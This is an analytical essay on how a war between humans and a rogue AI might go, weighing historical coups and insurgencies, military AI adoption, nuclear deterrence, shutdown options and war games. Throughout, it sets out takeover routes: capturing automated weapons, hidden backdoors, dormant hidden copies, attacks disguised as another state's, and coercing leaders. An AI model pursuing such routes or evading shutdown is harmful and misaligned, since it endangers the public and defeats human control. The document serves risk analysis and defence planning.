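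An open war against an AI that controlled factories, territory and weapons would have much in common with these cases. Each side could find the other's forces and cut off its supplies. But states have governments that can surrender, and most have a capital that an enemy can occupy. An AI might have neither, and a deal with it might fail because of the commitment problem.

### Insurgencies

RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, which Ben Connable and Martin Libicki wrote for the US Marine Corps in 2010, covers 89 insurgencies. According to a press account reproduced on the military blog Feral Jundi, the earliest was Mao's uprising in China, which began in 1934, and each had to have killed at least 1,000 people, among other conditions. Governments won 28 and insurgents won 26. Another 19 had mixed results, and 16 were still going on. The median insurgency lasted ten years.

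The ten-year median overstates how long a typical rebellion lasts, because police and soldiers crush many small groups before those groups have killed close to 1,000 people. A similar list of AI conflicts would leave out an AI that engineers deleted in its first week. The median is therefore relevant only to an AI that has already survived early attempts to remove it.

When a government defeats an insurgency, the violence usually fades slowly. An insurgency that passes its turning point shortly before year ten typically lasts until year 16. When insurgents win, the government tends to collapse quickly. In the summer of 1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000. His fighters won a few well-publicised victories, soldiers began to desert in large numbers, and the government fell on 1 January 1959. The collapse took about six months, at the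 end of a revolution that had lasted more than five years.

A rogue AI could be in a similar position to insurgents. RAND found that rebels rarely survive without a sanctuary, a place the government cannot reach. Among conflicts that one side won, rebels with a state sponsor won two for every one they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely won only one for every four they lost. For an AI, a sanctuary might be a data centre in a country that refused to switch it off. If losing a sponsor harms an AI as much as it seems to harm human rebels, diplomatic pressure on that country could shorten the conflict more than searching for hidden copies elsewhere. This is only a correlation, though, and sponsors may abandon rebels who are already losing.

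Humans could also be the insurgents, fighting an AI that had taken control. The comparison with past insurgencies is weaker here, because human rulers usually need the population to work, pay taxes and report on rebels. RAND treats civilians' willingness to inform as a sign of how well a government is doing. An AI with enough robots and cameras might need none of this, so it might have no reason to win people over. It also might not tire of war the way American voters tired of the war in Vietnam and turned against it.

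Insurgencies with more than two parties last longer and end less cleanly, which gives some support to the idea that rival AI factions would prolong a conflict. RAND also warns against assuming that any particular insurgency will last the median ten years. Some insurgencies that seemed finished have revived. The Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, for example, re-emerged about a decade after their defeat in 1992.

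### Coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, about half of which succeeded. It counts illegal and open attempts by the armed forces or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and it classes an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list gives the date and result of each attempt but not how long it took, so it provides no median to compare with those for wars and insurgencies. However, a seven-day threshold would make little sense if coups usually took months to decide.

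Coups are quick because the plotters try to take over the army's chain of command instead of defeating the army. They also try to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded. Each officer wants to avoid being on the losing side, so a group that seems to be in control may soon win enough support to take control.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a day, ended 46 years of democratic rule and stayed in power until 1990. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a capable AI might organise something similar remotely, with few warning signs.

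The comparison becomes closer as armies automate more of their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated forces could make coups more likely, because someone might use political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders or hacking to capture the AI that controls them. Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their troops did not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Replacing soldiers with robots that obeyed whoever held the right passwords would remove this protection.

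A coup also captures only one state. Suppose an AI had to seize all nine countries with nuclear weapons at once, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success, as past coups have had. Unless the nine armed forces shared a software flaw, it would succeed in all nine only about once in 500 tries. If it captured only some of them, it would face a war between states, and the median length of such wars is months, compared with days for coups.

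Coups that only partly succeed can lead to long wars. In July 1936, Spanish generals tried to take over their country in a few days. They took some cities but failed to take others, and the civil war that followed lasted nearly three years.

### Quick victories that did not happen

*Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a Brookings paper by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, argues that countries often start wars because they expect a new technology to bring a quick victory. In 1914, Germany planned to use its railways to defeat France rapidly and then turn on Russia, but it lost after four years. In 1941, Hitler sent troops deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and heavy bombing to defeat the Viet Cong. O'Hanlon warns that a partial advantage in AI will not make future wars easy or their length predictable.

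In Iraq, a forecast that was right about the invasion was wrong about the war as a whole. In 2003, the Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would bring an easy victory, and American forces did take Baghdad in three weeks. In the Correlates of War dataset, the invasion counts as an interstate war that ended after about six weeks. But by the time American troops left in December 2011, the fighting had lasted 105 months, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2019). The institute had estimated in December 2004 that the war would last around ten years. That forecast was reasonable, but the institute made it 21 months into the conflict, when it was already clear that American forces were fighting an insurgency. People trying to predict a conflict with an AI don't yet know which kind of conflict to prepare for.

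In 2022, Russia expected to defeat Ukraine about as easily as it had seized Crimea in 2014. The Ukrainian government stayed in Kyiv, the army kept fighting, and the war was still going on three years later. As in Spain, the war was long because the plan to quickly capture the government failed.

O'Hanlon acknowledges that quick victories sometimes happen. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and the seizure of Crimea succeeded. A list of failed forecasts cannot show how often leaders who expect a quick victory are wrong, because historians remember the disasters better than the easy successes. His warning is also aimed at governments, and an AI might judge its chances more carefully than Hitler did. But these forecasts often failed because the attacker underestimated how hard other people would fight, which is difficult to measure beforehand, however intelligent the attacker is.

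### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It knew this large technological lead was temporary, but did not use it to rule the world. The Soviet Union even blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States had its monopoly.

People disagree about whether the American lead in nuclear weapons was ever decisive. One participant in Grace's discussion argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and then building more bombs while the Soviet Union was still in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Losing several more cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. American bombers would also have had to get past Soviet air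 defences, and the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948.

Restraint may have mattered as much as weakness, in which case the lead was not decisive by Pimpale's standard. A third participant suggested that an AI might behave differently. The United States would probably have declined an even gamble between ruling the world and being destroyed, while an AI with no aversion to risk might have accepted it.

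*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the possible effect of advanced AI with the arrival of nuclear weapons, and warns that AI could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. In the 1940s, America was the only country with nuclear weapons, but this did not give it a monopoly on power. The bomb could destroy a city but not occupy one, find hidden factories or speed up the production of more bombs. An AI might help with all of these, so its owner's lead could grow over time, whereas America's shrank. This is only one case, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the history of how countries have coerced one another, and what this would look like with AI, among its open research questions.

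### Few cases and an unfamiliar opponent

The conquistadors are the most vivid evidence that a small force can win, but they are not three independent cases, because their victories took place within about 25 years and at least one of them learned from another. To the objection that he picked only successes, Kokotajlo replies that three such conquerors from one small region can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he did not leave out bigger targets that Spain failed to take.

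A fairer test would count how many of all small expeditions succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. This failure doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because Florida had no emperor to seize and no gold to pay for a second attempt, but it suggests that success depended on what the invaders found as well as on their own skill. A large technological gap also doesn't always lead to conquest. Japan was far behind when American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, but its leaders, unlike Atahualpa, had time to recognise the threat, and the country modernised its army and economy and kept its independence.

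The statistical samples have less of this problem because they were meant to include every case above a certain size. But they have the opposite bias, because they leave out conflicts that ended before many people died. The medians of 139 days and ten years are therefore probably too long to represent all attempts to seize power, including those by AI systems that humans would stop early.

The defeated rulers could not copy themselves, so when Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, nobody with the same memories and plans could take over. A new human soldier also takes about eighteen years to raise, while an AI that still had spare chips could replace a lost copy in minutes. Capturing the leader or wearing down its forces would therefore be less effective against an AI than against any past enemy.

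No past enemy depended on electricity either. Manco's followers could grow food in the forest for 36 years, but a running AI needs chips, power and cooling, which leave traces that its opponents can look for. An inactive copy on a disk would avoid leaving these traces, and someone could start it again years after the war had apparently ended.

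## Whether an AI could defeat or disable armed forces

Human armed forces hold nearly all of the world's power to compel others by physical force, so an AI trying to rule would have to deal with them. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) describes three ways it could do so, which are taking control of armies' existing weapons, building its own, and persuading or frightening armies into not fighting. Steckler was an aviation officer in the US Army and now works at the research organisation GovAI. He takes recent incidents seriously, including the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but doubts that they are early steps towards a military takeover.

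Steckler's main argument is that an AI is unlikely to get past every obstacle to taking power, though he accepts that no single one is insurmountable. The AI would have to want hard power, be able to defeat or deter armies, and meet people careless enough to let it. If a route to power had five independent steps, each with an even chance of success, it would succeed about 3 per cent of the time.

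Multiplying the probabilities of the steps like this can make a takeover look less likely than it is, because the result covers only one route. Three such routes would together give the AI about a 9 per cent chance. The steps are also related, since an AI that can deceive its developers can probably deceive a general, and an AI that stays hidden can wait until a missing step becomes possible. The number of obstacles therefore matters less than how long each one lasts and whether people use that time.

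### Taking over existing weapons

In the most common scenario, armies themselves hand control to AI. Steckler quotes Cotra, who imagines agents gradually taking over the work of an AI company while governments and armed forces come to depend on its systems. He also cites a LessWrong essay in which Khursheed and Turner argue that militaries are already giving AI this kind of control (*Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, August 2026). An AI in that position could behave well for years and then, without needing to break into anything, turn the weapons on their owners within hours.

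American forces have adopted some AI quickly. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million users in about six months, and that those users built 100,000 agents with it. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that militaries will adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive hacking.

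Steckler replies that this is far from controlling the weapons. The United States has over two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate and guard most of this equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

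An AI would therefore have to wait for armies to replace much of what they own, which they do slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made mounted charges obsolete. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its system for commanding nuclear forces until 2019.

Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, supports this argument in much more detail. Steckler also made the original argument, so the study isn't an independent check on it. It identifies eight kinds of barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. For example, the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. In 2023, the Pentagon promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline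 it had delivered only hundreds of drones. In 2024, the captain of a warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

Even in Ukraine, where the pressure to automate is enormous, every drone needs at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. AI guidance helps a drone reach its target after jamming has cut its link to the pilot, which raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. But a small drone can't carry the computers, sensors and batteries it would need to fight by itself.

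Other observers agree that change will be slow. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and now a vice president at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours that most drones are still largely remote-controlled. He expects competition to push humans out of decisions, but over decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a reorganisation meant to speed up adoption may add more bureaucracy.

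Steckler's Carnegie study also contains evidence against his conclusion. Pentagon analysts used to process fewer than 100 targets a day. Image-recognition software raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. At that rate, a hundred reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have less than ten minutes for each target. A person would still approve every strike, but would have little chance of noticing if the AI had shaped the list to suit its own aims. In 2025, the Pentagon also cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly three-quarters, leaving fewer people to find hidden faults.

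Khursheed and Turner's claim therefore fits military software better than weapons. Armies are letting AI influence decisions well before they let it fire, so a misaligned system could mislead commanders but not replace them. Steckler's claim that his equipment could not be disabled also applies only to the machines. Helicopters need fuel, spare parts and orders, and an AI that controlled the software that handles these might ground a squadron within weeks without tampering with any aircraft.

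An AI might be able to seize power without controlling most of an army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, partly because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. AI systems might also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. But soldiers stand aside for a general they expect to win and then govern them. They would have less reason to do so for a machine, so the AI would probably have to act through a human leader. Forethought recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one secret loyalty could not compromise all of them.

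War could greatly speed up the adoption of military AI. Ukraine used to take a year or two to test and approve an unmanned system, and now sometimes takes two weeks. Steckler expects a total war between the United States and a rival such as China to remove most political and bureaucratic resistance to it. This route to power could therefore open within a few years during a great-power war, but might take decades in peacetime.

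Preparing armed forces to fight with poor connections could help or hinder a rogue AI. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. An AI in a distant data centre could not direct weapons it had no connection to. But weapons built for these conditions would have to carry their own AI and act without supervision. If that AI were misaligned, jamming would cut off the humans who might have stopped it.

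### Building an arsenal

An AI could avoid the wait by making its own weapons. Steckler suggests that it might build automated factories, capture existing ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing. Cheap drones have made this more plausible. The American firm SpektreWorks, which may have only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for a low-cost attack drone that was flying in combat less than a year later. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance units for $300 each.

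An AI that had a few successful drone models would still need to build them in large numbers. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day and still hasn't won its war. If an AI secretly built 100,000, it could fight at that rate for 11 days. To fight for a year, it would need more than three million, along with people or machines to store, charge, move and launch them. The catapults that launch Ukraine's larger drones break after about twenty uses, so an AI using similar ones would have to keep replacing them.

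Parts for drones and uncrewed ships would be hard to obtain without anyone noticing. Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and the United States depends on China for many of the batteries, minerals and simpler chips that go into them. Some motor components have only two or three suppliers in the world. Companies that build uncrewed ships compete with data-centre developers for the same engines. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones without Chinese parts costs 100 times as much. An AI could avoid this expense by using Chinese parts, but it would still depend on factories that a government could close.

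More intelligence would help with some of these problems. A better AI might write vision software that runs on a small chip, which would remove one of the main technical limits in Ukraine. Better software would not fix a shortage of batteries, though, and Steckler expects shortages of physical parts to last for years even in a total war with abundant money. The United States mobilised rapidly in the Second World War, but only after two years of preparation while others fought. It also rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy.

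An AI would also be vulnerable while it was building robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers an AI that takes over one country and rules secretly through human puppets during this period. The essay says the AI would be most vulnerable to outside attack at this stage, and that other AI systems could use the delay to take over other countries. The country's own army might protect the factories, but a foreign government that discovered the AI was in control would have a strong reason to bomb them.

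An AI would not need to match the whole world's industry to launch a surprise attack on one country, but it would probably need at least a few years of production at the rates the United States has achieved so far. Some weapons, such as a deadly germ, would need little industry and could weaken every army at once, but they would also kill the people who keep the AI's computers running.

### The need for human workers

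Austin Gray, whose company builds uncrewed ships, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the intake of one. A crew would clear out the mess and repair the damage, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to do it. Data centres, power stations and chip factories have thousands of problems like this, which people deal with every day.

An AI that killed or drove away these people would begin to weaken. If it held 100,000 chips, a tenth of those remaining failed each year and it could make no more, it would have about 59,000 after five years. Electricity would probably fail sooner, because the grid needs fuel, repairs and people to reconnect lines after storms. To replace these workers, the AI would need robots that could mine, transport, repair and manufacture, including making more robots.

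This dependence protects people from being exterminated better than it protects them from being ruled. It gives the AI a strong reason to keep people alive, and to make a deal with them if it can't win outright. But people have worked for governments they hated, and most engineers at a power station would not know whose computers their electricity supplied.

An AI's dependence on human workers also affects when a war is over. An AI might capture several governments in a week but need human workers for another ten years. During that time, the workers could go on strike, sabotage the grid or secretly help an army in hiding, so humans could still reverse the AI's apparent victory. A patient AI would therefore prefer to automate industry first, with human approval, and seize power afterwards.

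### Persuading or frightening armies

The quickest way for an AI to win is to keep armies from fighting at all. Steckler imagines an AI that uses threats, blackmail or persuasion to get political or military leaders to order their forces to stand down. It might also gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody would dare to attack the AI. The AI would need no factories or robots, and leaders could give the order within hours.

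The leaders would have to believe the threat, and their forces would have to obey the order to surrender to a computer program. Many soldiers in the dozens of countries receiving that order might suspect it was forged. An open threat also warns every government that has not yet given in. An AI that had captured one president would gain more by hiding this and issuing orders that looked normal.

Threats raise the commitment problem again. A government gains nothing by disarming if it expects the AI to kill everyone afterwards, so the AI must convince people that they will be safe. That promise is more believable while the AI needs human workers than after robots can do the work.

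An AI might do better by confusing leaders than by frightening them. Leaders who face a cyberattack may not know whether it came from an AI, a criminal group or another state, and participants in the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential* treated identifying the attacker as a central task. An AI that made its attack look like the work of a foreign government could turn two armies against each other. But if it failed to fool both sides, it would reveal itself before it could resist them.

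A threat that only partly succeeds could lead to the kind of long stand-off Karnofsky describes, in which both sides could grow stronger. The delay would help humans more if they could train loyal AI systems, and hurt them more if the AI were secretly building robots.

### The problem of nuclear weapons

An AI that wanted to dominate the nine nuclear powers would have to capture their nuclear weapons, destroy them or discourage their use. Destroying them would be a hard test of how decisive a lead in AI could be, because a nuclear power deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to strike back. Some of these weapons are on submarines that are hard to find or on launchers that keep moving.

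Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a state could threaten and dominate its adversaries if AI removed their ability to strike back. Rodriguez's summary of the interview gives the example of an AI that locates and destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. An AI could also try to disable the systems that send launch orders, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even much better AI would make such a strike safe to attempt.

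An attacker very likely to destroy any given nuclear weapon could still fail to destroy a whole arsenal. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average two would survive, which could destroy two cities, and the chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

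This calculation treats each weapon as a separate problem. If every launch order went through one network, the attacker might disable the whole arsenal by exploiting a single flaw. Nuclear powers try to prevent that. A weapon is still dangerous after its network fails if its crew can act without new orders. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

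An AI attacker can test its sensors and simulate a strike, but it can't find out whether the whole plan works against the real enemy without starting the war. It would get only one attempt, so it couldn't learn by losing millions of times, as an AI can in chess. A mistake in the simulation could affect every part of the plan at once. The defender can also change the conditions by moving its launchers, adding decoys or giving local commanders more freedom.

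Some writers think a large enough lead in AI would overcome these difficulties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, and vast numbers of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) warns that a large lead in AI might make a successful first strike possible, and that such a strike could begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

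Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views of how AI would affect deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that superintelligence could enable a disarming strike. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that is hiding by producing better decoys and false signals.

Geist's argument is strong when the two sides have similar AI, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive, while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. It is weaker if the attacker is years ahead and can see through decoys that the defender still trusts. But some of Aschenbrenner's methods would require new sensors across whole oceans or enormous numbers of new machines. These might be quick to design, but building and placing them would take time, and the other side might notice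 meanwhile and threaten to strike first.

The physical arguments in this debate apply equally to a rogue AI. Acting without a government would not make submarines easier to find. Like a state, a rogue AI would have only one attempt, and it would probably have fewer ships, satellites and missiles than a state.

The threat of retaliation works very differently against an AI than against a state. A rogue AI may have no homeland, and its computers may be in the cities of the countries it is attacking. A government that fired nuclear missiles at those computers would kill its own people or start a war with a neighbour. A government also suffers terrible losses if even one enemy weapon survives, whereas an AI with copies on four continents might accept the loss of several data centres. In the example, an attack that left two weapons would perhaps be a success for the AI, though it would be a disaster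 for a state.

Nuclear deterrence would still have some effect on an AI until robots could replace human industry. A nuclear war would destroy the power stations, factories and workers that the AI needed, so it would have reason to fear one even though nobody could aim at its homeland. This reason would become much weaker once the AI had its own protected industry.

An AI might also not try to disarm anyone. If it controlled a nuclear power's leaders or launch systems, that country's arsenal would protect the AI from attack. Other governments would face the same choice as with any hostile nuclear state, and they have usually chosen not to invade. Nuclear weapons make it harder for an AI to conquer the world quickly, but they could help it hold one country for decades.

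### Switching off a rogue AI

Humans could win quickly only if they had some way to disable the AI permanently. If it is in one known building, they could disconnect the network, cut the power and wait until the back-up generators run out of fuel, or send in soldiers. These measures are simple and take fewer resources than a war. Their main weakness is that people have to find the AI before it copies itself elsewhere.

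Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. A rogue AI might therefore spread until only an internet shutdown could remove it, a possibility that Carlsmith raised. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines this extreme case, in which the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. It considers three methods that the United States could perhaps use alone, at short notice and worldwide.

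The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse could put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But a building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large computing centres may be better protected than most buildings. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment without setting one off.

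Covering the mainland United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on themselves and fire back. The pulses could also cripple the electricity and communications that humans needed to keep fighting, while the AI restored itself from protected back-ups.

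A global internet shutdown would do less permanent harm. Governments could interfere with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect cables and exchanges. This might stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But a complete shutdown would be difficult because many independent organisations run the internet and traffic can often take another path. It would also immediately disrupt payments, hospitals and deliveries, and a copy of the AI inside an isolated data centre could keep running.

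The third method is to release software against the AI. Vermeer considers "digital vermin", simple programs that would spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and "hunter/killer" AI that would attack it directly. If this worked, it would do less damage to everyone else. Neither kind exists in a proven form, and people might lose control of it too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. This conclusion is too pessimistic for rogue AI in general, because Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and assumes an AI that may be able to survive without human maintainers. Until robots can replace those maintainers, governments acting together could shut down the large computing sites one by one. Copies of the AI might survive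 on smaller machines, but there would be fewer of them and they would run more slowly.

Stopping the supply of chips would work too slowly to end a war by itself. As the example of the 100,000 chips suggests, an AI could run for years on the chips it already had, but it would struggle to expand or train a better successor. A power cut can stop an unprotected site immediately. The two measures are more useful together, because a chip embargo prevents the AI from rebuilding what it loses in a power cut.

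All these measures are least disruptive when the evidence of danger is weakest. A government that sees one agent misbehave could disconnect a single data centre, but its owner would object and the alarm might be false. By the time everyone accepts the danger, the AI may have spread so far that only a national or global shutdown would help. Even then, the AI could keep running in a country that refused to take part.

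Armies that adopt AI slowly would survive an AI shutdown more easily. Steckler's helicopters can fly without the internet, and their pilots can recognise an order without a data centre. A force that relied on a few AI suppliers for targeting, logistics and communications might disable itself by switching off the AI. Governments could preserve the option of a shutdown by making their forces practise fighting without AI.

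### Which obstacles delay an AI and which prevent it from winning

Slow procurement, weak on-board computers and a shortage of robots would only delay an AI that people continued to trust. The AI could help armies and companies overcome these obstacles, and be paid for it. Steckler expects the world to grow more alert to AI risks in the meantime. If so, the delay might save people, but if people take years without a disaster as proof of safety, the delay will help the AI instead.

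Human crews and offline weapons can prevent an AI from taking over existing forces for as long as armies choose to keep enough of them, but a government losing a war could reverse that choice within months. An AI cannot exterminate people and survive until machines can maintain the whole supply chain from mines to chips without human workers. The difficulty of finding every hidden nuclear weapon may last longest of these protections. It keeps countries from being disarmed but does little against an AI that can tolerate retaliation or already controls a government.

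An AI could therefore wait for most of these obstacles to disappear before it fought, but one that had to act early would face nearly all of them. An early attack might badly disrupt power and communications, but the AI would have few weapons and no industry of its own. Humans would probably defeat it quickly once they found its main computers, but they could spend years searching for them.

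## War games, written scenarios and expert surveys

How quickly humans found and fought a rogue AI would depend partly on how officials behave in a crisis. Researchers explore this with war games, in which people play the officials, and with written scenarios and surveys. All of these collect human judgement. They can show which steps towards a takeover informed people find believable and where a government might get stuck, but not how often an AI would win, because whoever designs the game or writes the story chooses many of the conditions that decide the result.

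### Officials facing a rogue AI

In October 2025, RAND published the results of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. It ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting that spring, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

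When the game begins, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players don't know who is responsible. Their plans depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly do while mobilising against China.

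The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They leaned towards more aggressive action because they worried about further attacks.

A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. In all four runs, the players wanted to counter-attack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to switch off infected machines, but they didn't know which machines were most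 at risk or whether the government could switch them off. The government would need help from the companies that built and operated the machines, and some of those companies might be foreign. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response.

Players disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI of its own to defend against such attacks.

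The week between the attack and its attribution was part of RAND's script, so it doesn't show how long investigators would need. RAND gives no figures for how long the players' responses would take, and the game stops after the second round without a winner. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were responding to an AI that had already spread around the world when the game began.

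The harm from a lost week depends on how fast the AI spreads. If the number of computers it controls doubles every day, it will have 128 times as many after a week, and a day's delay in identifying the attacker could turn a quick human victory into a long search. If the number doubles every month, it will have only about 18 per cent more after a week. Officials could then spend that week making sure they had the right enemy, and they would have good reason to, since a mistake could start a war with China.

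### Games that humans lost

David Krueger took part in a game in Washington that ended badly. Its organisers based it on *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI takes over its own development and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The players included well-known AI experts and former government officials.

In the game, the AI rebelled openly. The players spent a few months shutting down AI internationally and unplugging the servers, but by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, perhaps by manipulating people or hacking. They judged that they had lost, but they did not play out the defeat.

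The players' judgement was probably right if the AI could do superhuman work on a handful of machines. But if it needed thousands of chips to think quickly or train a successor, the shutdown would have left it weak, and humans might have had years to look for it. The game better supports the narrower point that a shutdown lasting months gives an AI time to hide. The shutdown also left the players without the kind of defensive AI that some of RAND's players wanted.

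Organisers control much of what the AI can do in such games. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, who previously worked at OpenAI, describes playing the AI in another game based on *AI 2027*. The organisers made the AI's abilities grow at the scenario's pace, and a dice roll determined that it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. A human player may therefore make the AI too weak, though the other players may also make it too strong by conceding that a superintelligence would find an answer to anything they tried.

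Each half-hour round of Adler's game represented a few months, so a three-day conflict and a three-month conflict might take the same number of turns. This makes the game a poor way to measure how long the fighting would last.

Two more games of this type, each with one government that was competent and worried about AI, had opposite results. In one, the US government was far more worried, and more competent, than the player who described the games expects it to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and the AI systems won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad than the US, which was ahead and wouldn't stop, and it had little to offer the US in exchange for stopping. China also had little time, because that game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

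In the game that humans lost, the AI systems gained much of their influence by advising powerful people, before they were superhuman at everything. The player wasn't sure that real AI would be so persuasive. Although the game allowed for thousands or millions of AI factions with different goals, the five largest held about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. Another organiser could reasonably have spread these resources more evenly, and the AI systems might then have obstructed each other more.

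### Written scenarios

Writing a scenario requires explaining how an AI gets from one step to the next. Two works from 2025 are useful to compare with *AI 2027*. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* tells a story of deliberate mass killing. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, without any AI having to attack.

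| | *AI 2027*, "race" ending | Clymer | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preparation | Nearly 3 years | About 4 months | None needed |
| Open conflict | Hours, then a hunt for survivors | About 6 months | None |
| AI actors | Two main systems, which make a deal | One attacker, with several rivals | Many |
| What settles the outcome | A germ infects almost everyone before anyone notices | Human armies can't replace their losses | Institutions no longer need people |

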